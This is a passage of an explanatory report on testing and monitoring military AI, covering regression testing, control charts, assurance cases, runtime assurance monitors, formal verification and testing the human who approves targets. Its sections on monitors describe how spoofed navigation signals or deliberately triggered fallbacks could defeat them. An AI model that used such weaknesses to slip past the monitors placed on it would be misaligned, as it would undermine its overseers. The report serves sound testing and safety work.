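If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a team has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A common remedy is to repeat the test with fresh trials after an alarm and block the update only if the second test also fails. This cuts the chance of wrongly blocking an update during the year to 12%. It also cuts the chance of catching a real fall in performance from 80% to 64%, so the team may need more trials in each test.

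Comparing each update only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. Suppose five updates in a row each lower the program's success rate by one percentage point, from 95% to 90% overall. With 340 trials of each version, each comparison has only about a one-in-eight chance of setting off the alarm, and there's roughly an even chance that none of the five does. The team should also compare each update with a fixed reference version, such as the one that passed the operational test.

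Developers who see the same test tasks every week will eventually fit the system to them, even unintentionally. The Department of Defense's manual therefore separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with testers to measure the trained model. The fourth, the independent test data, shares no examples with the others, and testers keep it from the developers. It must also include unfamiliar situations and grow over time. For the headquarters program, this would mean withholding some exercises entirely. Those tasks become less independent each time a contractor learns which ones its program failed, so testers have to keep adding new ones.

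### Records for investigating a result

To find out why the targeting aid listed the ambulance on its fourth trial, an engineer needs several kinds of record.

| Record | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model and of its training data | Confirm which system ran, and trace a fault to the examples behind it |
| Settings, prompt template and random seed | Repeat the same random choices |
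| Raw inputs, exactly as the model received them | Separate a difference in the picture from a difference in the software |
| Contents of memory when the trial began | Restore the starting state |
| Hardware, number format and software libraries | Rule out differences in rounding |
| Full logs with times | See which message or tool response arrived first |
| Scores, who or what gave them, and every rerun | Check whether the scoring changed, or someone dropped a failure |

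If a replay from these records leaves the ambulance off the list, they are missing something that mattered.

Raw inputs take up the most storage. Compressed video from a drone takes up perhaps 9 gigabytes an hour, but compression slightly alters nearly every pixel, and a classifier that is sensitive to small changes may respond differently to the recording than it did in flight. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes up about 670 gigabytes an hour. As a compromise, engineers can save exact copies of only the frames around each detection, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because when the classifier misses a vehicle, there is no detection to mark those frames for saving.

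Someone also has to own the records. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers work with the program manager to ensure that the contract provides access to the developer's trained model, data and version-control system. The Pentagon's operational test office keeps much of its test data in a repository run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. GAO found that when a support contract stopped during the office's 2025 reorganisation, staff access to test data was disrupted for about two months. GAO has since raised with Congress the question of whether the department should run a repository itself.

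### Control charts after fielding

Once a unit is using a system, testers want to notice a decline in its performance without planning a new experiment every month. Factories do this with a chart that Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised in the 1920s. The chart shows the quality of successive batches, with limits drawn at the edge of normal variation. Workers investigate a batch that falls outside the limits and otherwise leave the process alone.

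Suppose officers score the headquarters program's summaries in batches of 100, and the program normally succeeds 95% of the time. By chance alone, the batch success rates have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Chart limits are usually three standard deviations from the average, so the lower limit here is 88.5%, and the alarm sounds at 88 successes or fewer. If nothing has changed, about one batch in 230 will trigger a false alarm. If the success probability falls to 90%, each batch has about a 30% chance of triggering the alarm, so the officers will wait three or four batches for it on average.

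A cumulative-sum chart detects small declines sooner because it doesn't start afresh with each batch. For this example, the officers would add 13 points for every failure and subtract one for every success, never letting the total drop below zero. Successes soon offset a few scattered failures, but a sustained rise in the failure rate pushes the total up to the alarm level. If that level were set so that false alarms were as rare as with the batch chart, the cumulative-sum chart would detect the fall to 90% after about 240 summaries on average, compared with roughly 340 for the batch chart.

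Both charts assume that batches differ only by chance. In the field, one batch may come from a quiet week and another from a battle. Limits calculated from the binomial model would then be too narrow, and the officers would get alarms whenever the work got harder. They can widen the limits to match the spread they saw in early batches, or keep separate charts for different kinds of work.

When an alarm is real, the officers next need to find out whether the system or its surroundings changed. They can rerun the fielded program on a fixed set of stored reports. If it still succeeds on 95% of them, the program is probably the same and the new reports are different, perhaps because the enemy has changed tactics. If its success rate on the stored reports has also fallen, someone has probably altered the program or the server it runs on.

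The hardest part is getting scores, because a crew may never learn whether the targeting aid correctly identified the vehicle they attacked. Units can score a random sample later, when better information comes in. Meanwhile, they can watch for warning signs that are visible without knowing the right answer, such as crews overruling the aid more often or images becoming darker than those in its training data. Engineers call a change in inputs data drift. It means that old test results may no longer apply, though the system may still be working well.

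### What the official rules require

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, covers most of these jobs in general terms. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the models, what regression testing will follow, and how performance relates to earlier results. Program managers must specify in advance which events after fielding will trigger more testing. Testers must automate as much of the testing as they can, detect data drift in good time, and support monitoring of the fielded system, including ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

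The manual doesn't specify how many repeat runs to do or how large a fall counts as a problem. Its instruction to consider stochastic behaviour is about differences between models produced by repeated training, so a program could arguably follow it without ever repeating a trial of the model it delivers. The lack of detail is partly by design. CSIAC's slides describe manuals as setting out what the department requires and guidebooks as explaining how to do it.

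For weapons, testers also have to satisfy Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023. After any change that follows initial operational testing, the directive requires a regression test, automated where feasible, to check that critical safety features still work and to identify any new operating states (modes the weapon can enter). Each new state then needs its own tests. This works well for a missile that gains a new search mode, but a retrained classifier may have the same modes as before and a different error rate, which a list of states wouldn't reveal.

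Allied guidance is broader. NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing throughout a system's life within well-defined uses, and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation. Australian defence scientists published a method for ethical AI in 2021 that includes traceability among its main headings. In practice, traceability depends on the kind of records described above.

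The American manual still excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI in the summer of 2026. In July, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed the manual with its original date and no changes. In June, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no replacement for the instruction that the manual implements. A revision may be coming. In March, the operational test office, DOT&E, said in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals". The office also said it would keep designed experiments and rigorous statistical analysis.

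### The 30-day target for new models

However, the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 directs the department's chief AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). It also makes this a primary criterion in buying models. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud.

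The memo lists testing and certification among areas with "blockers" to remove. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. The board therefore can't waive Congress's rule that major programs need an operational test before full production. The 2024 manual is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive much of it, even though under the manual the director of operational testing decides on exceptions for the most closely watched programs.

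Two of the strategy's seven leading projects involve technology that the manual excludes. GenAI.mil is to give commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Agent Network is to develop agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. More general testing rules may still apply to these projects, but the department's most specific manual on AI contains no guidance for testing them.

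Whether 30 days is enough depends on what has to be tested. Comparing two versions of the headquarters program on 340 report sets each produces 680 summaries. If three officers each spend five minutes on every summary, scoring takes 170 hours of their combined time, or about a week and a half of full-time work for each officer. A team that has its report sets, scoring rule and automated reruns ready could finish within 30 days. Checking whether severe failures have risen from 1% to 2% would take about 1,800 summaries per version and more than 900 hours of scoring. A drone team that can manage 20 flights a day would need 34 days for 680 flights, plus time for analysis.

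The deadline is therefore realistic for software if the testers have prepared, at least for detecting moderate declines in average performance. It leaves very little time to detect rare failures or run outdoor trials, and a team that starts collecting test cases on the day a model comes out cannot meet it.

### Who is watching the fielded systems

Replacing models this often makes monitoring more important. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, gives some idea of how ready the department is to do it. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO looked at ten of them, including automatic target recognition and AI agents, and surveyed an official about each.

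Three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. The ten projects were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the other 368, and some were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have settled its monitoring plan. But the 2024 manual requires that plan as part of the test strategy, so not knowing is a concern for any project close to fielding. The department's principles for responsible AI also encourage monitoring, though they come from a memo and aren't binding in the way an instruction is.

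In February, the division that helps the rest of the department apply those principles had three of its ten authorised staff, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council where different parts of the department discuss such problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. By 22 October the department had done neither, a GAO representative told the reporter of the KJZZ story.

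The independent test office has gaps beyond the staff cuts described in the first section. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of about 110 programs on the "middle tier" path, a faster route for buying new equipment. Some of its staff worried that the armed services could use that route to avoid tests the law requires. The reorganisation also eliminated the office's directorate for policy and emerging technologies.

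### The case for speed and the case for fuller testing

Hegseth argues in the January memo that military AI is a race, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants units to try new systems, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers in testing as operational risks.

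There is a good argument for limiting retesting, because delay also harms people. Suppose an army's current drone software finds 80% of enemy vehicles and a new version finds 90%. If its drones pass over 1,000 vehicles a month, each month of extra testing leaves another 100 undetected. Updates also repair known faults, and no test range can fully imitate a thinking enemy. GAO has criticised slow, one-off testing, and in December 2025 it recommended that the department revise its policies to require repeated rounds of testing with continuing feedback from users. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that such practices were largely missing from the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending.

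Supporters of fuller testing also want useful systems soon. GAO argues that the department must develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as AI that works in operations. Testing also shows operators where a system fails, which they need to know to decide when to use it. In the drone example, the 90% figure has to come from testing. Without comparing the two versions, the army might be replacing software that finds 80% of vehicles with software that finds 70%.

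Much of the disagreement is about whether people will notice errors while using the system. Field feedback is good at catching crashes, since somebody will complain within the hour if the headquarters program goes down, but it is bad at catching mistakes in fluent text. If the program writes a summary that names the wrong bridge, the commander may blame the intelligence reports or never find out. The Department of War memo calls for measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission. Usage is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can rely heavily on a program that is often wrong, and effect on the mission is only informative if someone scores a sample of the responses.

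When to test a new version also depends on whether a unit can undo its mistakes. An office that dislikes a new model's summaries of supply reports can go back to the old model that afternoon, so it risks little by trying the new one early, provided the old one still runs and somebody is watching the results. A missile can't be recalled once its software has picked the wrong vehicle. Monitoring that software after fielding can only help prevent later mistakes, so testers have to compare it with the old version before it is fielded.

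## What test evidence can justify when responses vary

Before an army fields new missile software, someone has to decide whether the test results are good enough. The National Academies committee on Air Force AI says decision-makers need justified confidence, which is certainty based on evidence from a system's design and testing. This means believing that the system will perform as needed, but no more strongly than the evidence supports.

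Justified confidence differs from both statistical confidence and trust. Statistical confidence describes only how often a method of calculation errs. Trust is the operator's state of mind, and an operator may rely on a bad system because its display looks professional, or ignore a good one after a single embarrassing mistake.

Trustworthiness is a property of both the system and the way people use it. The committee adopted a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well, dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and works with people who dependably use it correctly. An untested system could meet this definition, but nobody would yet be justified in saying that it does.

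Tate calls a system assured when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. The same drone might be assured for photographing a border but not for choosing targets. The committee expects users who have seen a system do well at low-risk tasks to have more confidence in it at high-risk ones. They may well, but that added confidence is justified only if the two kinds of task are difficult for the same reasons.

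### A correct bound on the wrong flights

A team tests the vehicle detector on a reconnaissance drone in 59 flights, under conditions drawn at random from those on its desert range. The detector finds the vehicle every time. The team can say with 95% confidence, using the binomial calculation, that the detector succeeds on at least 95% of such flights. The true success rate is 99%, so the bound is correct.

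The army then sends the drone to a wooded region where the enemy hides 40% of its vehicles under nets. The detector still finds 99% of the uncovered vehicles, but only half of the covered ones. Its success rate is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 79%.

The team's arithmetic was right, but a commander had no good reason to expect at least 95% success in the woods, because none of the test flights included a net. More flights on the same range would have made the commander's expectation even less accurate. After 299 perfect flights, the team could have claimed at least 99%.

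### Building an assurance case

A confidence bound allows for luck in the trials a team ran, but not for unrepresentative conditions, bad scoring or a change of version. Engineers can address these in an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting them. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems also tells them to list "defeaters", which are doubts that would undermine the claim if true, and to answer each one.

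*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from the Pentagon's chief AI office and two research organisations, proposes a three-phase process for building an assurance case. Every case starts from the same top-level claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. In the first phase, developers define the scope, divide the claim into smaller ones, and decide what evidence each needs and who will judge it. In the second, they test and improve the system until those people accept the case. The third phase lasts as long as the system is in service, because the case can fail if the system or its surroundings change. This is one reason to monitor the system after fielding.

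The framework sets no pass marks and leaves the choice of test methods to developers. It can therefore cover systems as different as chatbots and torpedoes, but two offices could apply it to the same drone and reach opposite decisions. Kapusta and colleagues leave templates and examples to future work.

A short case for the drone's detector might begin with the claim that, in daylight over open farmland, the drone reports at least 90% of the armoured vehicles it passes within 400 metres. The argument is that the team tested a fair sample of the planned area, that the misses don't form a pattern an enemy could exploit, and that the fielded drones match the tested one. All the figures are invented.

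| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test sites resemble the planned area | 150 sites drawn at random, using maps and weather records | The enemy uses nets or decoys that the test left out |
| The drone finds at least 90% of vehicles across such sites | One pass per site, with 143 finds, giving a lower bound of 91% at 95% confidence | Scorers accepted vague reports as finds |
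| The misses don't come from one type of site | Repeat runs: ten more passes over each of the seven sites where the drone missed | The drone keeps missing at sites with something in common |
| The fielded drones match the tested one | Repeat runs: 10,000 stored pictures processed again on production drones, with identical scores | A later update changes the software |

As with any reruns of failures, the 70 extra passes don't count towards the success rate, but they show what kind of misses the drone makes. At five of the seven sites, it finds the vehicle on eight or nine of the ten new passes, so the first miss looks like run-to-run variation. At the other two, where the vehicle stands against a line of trees, the drone misses it on all ten.

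This pattern rules out the claim that the misses don't come from one type of site. The developer could fix the detector, or the team could exclude tree lines from the scope. If 12 of the 150 sites had tree lines, the other 138 contain five misses, and the lower bound rises slightly, to about 92%. But the team chose this exclusion after seeing the results, so it should check the new claim at new sites. For the exclusion to be usable, crews must also know when they are searching a tree line and have another way to search it.

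The guidebook lists as one drawback of assurance cases that overall confidence is difficult to calculate. Strong evidence on one point can't make up for a guess on another. If nobody knows whether the enemy will cover its vehicles with nets, another thousand flights over uncovered vehicles won't show whether the drone is ready.

### Runtime assurance

When testers can't get enough evidence about an AI component, designers can limit the harm it can cause. Runtime assurance adds a separate, simpler monitor that overrides or replaces the component when it leaves set limits. For example, an AI controller might steer a drone that must not cross a border:

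1. The monitor reads the drone's position, speed and heading many times a second. It calculates how close the drone would come to the border if it began to turn away now.
2. A switching rule compares that distance with a safety margin. While the margin is intact, the AI's commands go through unchanged.
3. When the margin runs out, a fallback takes over and flies a fixed turn away from the border. Engineers have already verified that the drone can complete this turn.

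The switching distance depends on how far the drone travels before it can turn away from the border. A drone flying at 30 metres per second in a 45-degree bank turns in a circle with a radius of speed² / (*g* × tan 45°), or about 92 metres, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If it flies straight at the border and needs one second to start turning, it covers another 30 metres. With 5 metres allowed for position error, the fallback has to take over at least 127 metres from the border. A wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards the border raises this distance to about 190 metres, so a monitor designed for still air would switch too late to stop the drone from crossing.

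The drone will stay on its side of the border whatever commands the AI sends, even if they differ in every run, as long as the monitor tracks the drone's position correctly, the switch acts in time and the turn works. The safety argument therefore depends on those parts, which engineers can build from conventional code and well-understood mechanics.

Runtime assurance is attractive for aircraft because it is meant to preserve safety even if nobody can fully verify the main controller. Hobbs (2023), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes neural-network controllers as difficult or impossible to certify under the military's airworthiness criteria.

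A fallback can also reduce the testing needed to show that failures are rare. If the AI heads for the border on one flight in 50, and the fallback fails in one takeover in 1,000, the drone crosses once in 50,000 flights. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the crossing rate is no higher than that would take about 150,000 flights without a crossing. Showing the same for the fallback's failure rate takes 2,995 successful takeovers, and testers can start each one near the border and run many of them in a simulator. However, multiplying the two rates assumes that the failures are independent. A gale might both cause the AI to head for the border and blow the drone across it while the fallback is turning the drone away.

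Testers still need to know how well the AI does its job, because a drone that never crosses the border may still fail to find any vehicles. They also have to test how the AI, the monitor and the fallback work together. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI, they should check that the monitor detects trouble in real time, that control passes smoothly in both directions, that the fallback can perform the mission adequately, and that the parts don't produce new problems together. For instance, a drone might keep switching between the AI, which steers it toward the border, and the fallback, which turns it away.

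Some monitors check the AI itself instead of the drone's position. They might check whether a picture is unlike anything in the training data, or whether a tiny change to it would change the AI's answer. Testers have to measure how often these checks miss real problems and how often they raise false alarms. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They often can when the monitor only has to check whether the drone has crossed a border, but a monitor that has to recognise a strange picture may need a learned component of its own.

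### A fighter pilot tries to break the limits

In September 2024, researchers working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried runtime assurance on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends the pilot's command with the fallback's instead of switching abruptly between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

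The weight λ depends on how much margin the aircraft would have left if the fallback took over immediately. It is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and reaches 1 when no margin remains. The fallback was a level turn of up to 180 degrees.

Over five flights, the test team completed 14 planned tests. It set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, an invisible wall in the airspace, and a limit of 4 g on the force felt by the pilot. Some tests combined several of these limits. The pilot tried to break them, for example by banking hard towards the wall while the system turned the aircraft away.

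The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and on the right side of the wall. It exceeded the force limits by fractions of a g because the software capped the commanded force, but the real controls overshot the command. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and it lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, which is accurate as a count of completed tests but does not reflect the overshoots.

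Even if the team had drawn the tests at random, the binomial calculation for 14 successes in 14 trials would give 95% confidence only that the success probability is at least about 81%. Most of the confidence has to come from a mathematical proof that the blended commands keep the aircraft within its limits. The proof applies to a simplified model of the aircraft, a point mass flying without wind. The flights tested whether this model was close enough to the real jet, and the overshoots show one respect in which it wasn't.

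The system supervised a human, although its designers intend it for AI pilots too. A pilot who is trying to break the limits tests the system hard, but an AI may fail differently. The proof assumes that a tiny change in the aircraft's state never makes the incoming command jump, and a learned controller that chooses between separate manoeuvres could violate this assumption. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes putting limits on a neural network that flew a simulated VISTA. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes tests of such limits on a neural network that controlled real drones. Singletary runs a company that is turning this research into products, so an independent test would be valuable.

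### Where limits don't help

A monitor can't respond to a hazard it can't sense. If an enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals, the drone may cross the border while its monitor calculates that it is still well short of it. A monitor that only checks a map won't detect a power line missing from that map. The plan for an earlier test of a neural-network controller on the VISTA, described in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), relied on a human safety pilot to take over if an unexpected aircraft came close.

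The fallback may also be dangerous in combat. Circling at a fixed height is safe on a test range but makes a drone an easy target near an anti-aircraft gun. Shutting down a faulty jammer may expose the aircraft it protects. An enemy who learns what triggers the fallback can trigger it on purpose. Testers therefore need to try the fallback in the situations where it will take over, with an opposing force that knows about it.

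Errors of judgement are the hardest to limit because no simple rule can exclude them. A monitor can block attacks within 500 metres of a hospital on its map, but to identify an ambulance elsewhere it would need another classifier, which would need the same kind of testing as the first. It also can't detect whether the headquarters program has named the wrong bridge. Richard and colleagues thought that evidence could eventually show that software enforces explicit rules on planning agents, but a foolish plan can still comply with all of those rules.

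### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can resolve some doubts about a system without trials. It proves mathematically that the system has a stated property for every input in a defined set, whereas testing covers only a sample of those inputs.

In a simple case, one neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, doubles the brightness of one pixel and subtracts the brightness of another. If camera noise keeps the first pixel between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3) and 1.1 (1.2 − 0.1). If the network reports a truck whenever the result is above 0.3, it will report a truck for every combination of brightnesses in those ranges, which no number of repeat runs could establish.

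A verifier calculates a range of possible values for each neuron in turn, but the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything. To narrow them, the verifier has to consider separate cases. Many neurons output zero when their total is negative, so if the total could be either positive or negative, the verifier may have to check both cases. With 50 such neurons, there could be 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion. Verifiers have ways to rule out many combinations at once, but these don't always work.

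The model size at which verification becomes impractical depends on the tool. Verifiers that check a network's actual code, including its rounding, can handle only small networks. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper end of what they could handle. Specialised tools that analyse a mathematical description of the network can handle much larger ones, though their limit depends on the network's design and the range of inputs. An annual competition compares these tools on speed and on how well they handle larger problems. Its latest results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

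Proofs about a whole military model are still a long way off, partly because the models are so large. The Department of Defense notes that image models can have hundreds of millions of internal numbers and language models billions. Another obstacle is defining what to prove. A verifier can prove that small changes to one stored picture won't change its label, but proving that a classifier never mistakes an ambulance for a tank would first require a mathematical definition of every possible picture of an ambulance.

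Formal verification therefore works best alongside trials. In the drone's assurance case, a proof could show that sensor noise alone can't change the label on certain stored pictures, while test flights would measure what happens when the drone shifts half a metre and the whole picture moves. Engineers could also verify the border monitor and its switch, which are small enough for a proof to cover every case in their design.

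### Testing the person who approves

Many proposals rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. The Department of Defense treats a human fallback as another part to test, and tells testers to look for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but having an approval button doesn't show that a weapon meets this requirement.

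The relevant measure is the share of wrong proposals that people reject. If a targeting aid proposes an ambulance in 2% of cases and crews reject 90% of those proposals, crews approve an ambulance in 0.2% of cases. If they reject only half, the figure is 1%. Testers also have to count the correct proposals that crews reject, because a crew that rejected every proposal would score 100% on the first measure.

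To measure how often crews catch the aid's errors, testers can mix known errors into a realistic series of proposals without telling the crews which ones are wrong. If crews rejected all of 29 errors, testers could conclude with 95% confidence, by the binomial calculation, that crews catch at least 90%. At the aid's real error rate of 2%, a series needs about 1,450 proposals to include 29 errors. At 30 seconds each, that is about 12 hours of work, which testers should spread over many crews because one attentive officer's results don't represent the whole army's.

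If testers made half the proposals wrong to save time, crews would soon learn to be suspicious. In the field, an officer who has approved 200 correct proposals in a row may barely look at the next one. A more accurate aid could make this worse by giving crews fewer reasons to stay alert. Tests therefore need realistic error rates, fatigue and time pressure. An officer who has a minute to decide may notice that a proposed target is an ambulance, but miss it with only eight seconds.

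People and software can also fail for the same reason. If smoke hides the red cross on an ambulance from the camera, an officer watching the same video can't see it either. Crews might reject 90% of the software's errors overall but only 20% of those made in smoke. Showing crews a second source, such as a radio report of where medical units are, would probably help more than asking another officer to watch the same video.

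### Whether to field with limits or wait

Supporters of runtime assurance argue that it lets forces use systems they can't fully predict. The basic idea is sound, although Singletary and colleagues' own flights don't support their claim that, with their system attached, engineers could test and deploy new algorithms "without additional safety risks". If designers can define the harm as a boundary, sense when the system is approaching it and stop the system safely, variation in the AI's commands matters much less. An army could reasonably field the reconnaissance drone with a verified border limit and only moderate evidence of how many vehicles it finds, provided commanders don't treat an empty report as proof that an area is clear.

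A physical limit can sometimes replace a difficult judgement. A ship's defensive gun might fire only at objects that approach at low altitude and faster than any airliner flies. The software then doesn't have to recognise airliners, though it still needs a way to avoid firing at friendly jets.

The case for waiting is strongest where no such limit exists and a mistake is permanent. One example is a weapon that must tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle in a town, with no time for a person to check its choice. No simple limit would prevent its mistakes, and there is no reliable second check to catch them. Restricting the weapon to one area would confine its mistakes to that area but not make them acceptable there. Until testers can show that such mistakes are acceptably rare in conditions like those of the town, commanders cannot justifiably be confident in using it there, however good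 its average score.

The National Academies committee supported "field to learn", its term for giving users a system after rigorous initial testing and using their feedback to improve it. But it also recommended leaning towards caution until the Air Force had more experience with AI. One speaker told the committee that a system's performance might be so compelling that leaders would have to field it before they fully trusted it.

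That argument should be taken seriously because human crews also misidentify vehicles, and they will keep doing so while an army waits. If a fair comparison showed that crews attacked ambulances less often with the aid than without it, refusing to use it would be hard to defend. But the comparison has to use the same kinds of scenes and count attacks on ambulances separately from missed tanks, because a higher average score could come entirely from finding more tanks.

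While the army waits, it can still run the system outside the test range, using Porter and colleagues' idea of recording what a system would have done. Crews can run the targeting aid during real missions with its list hidden from them, and analysts can later compare the list with what the vehicles turned out to be. This won't show how crews would respond to the aid's proposals, so the army would still need to test crews and the aid together before relying on human approval.
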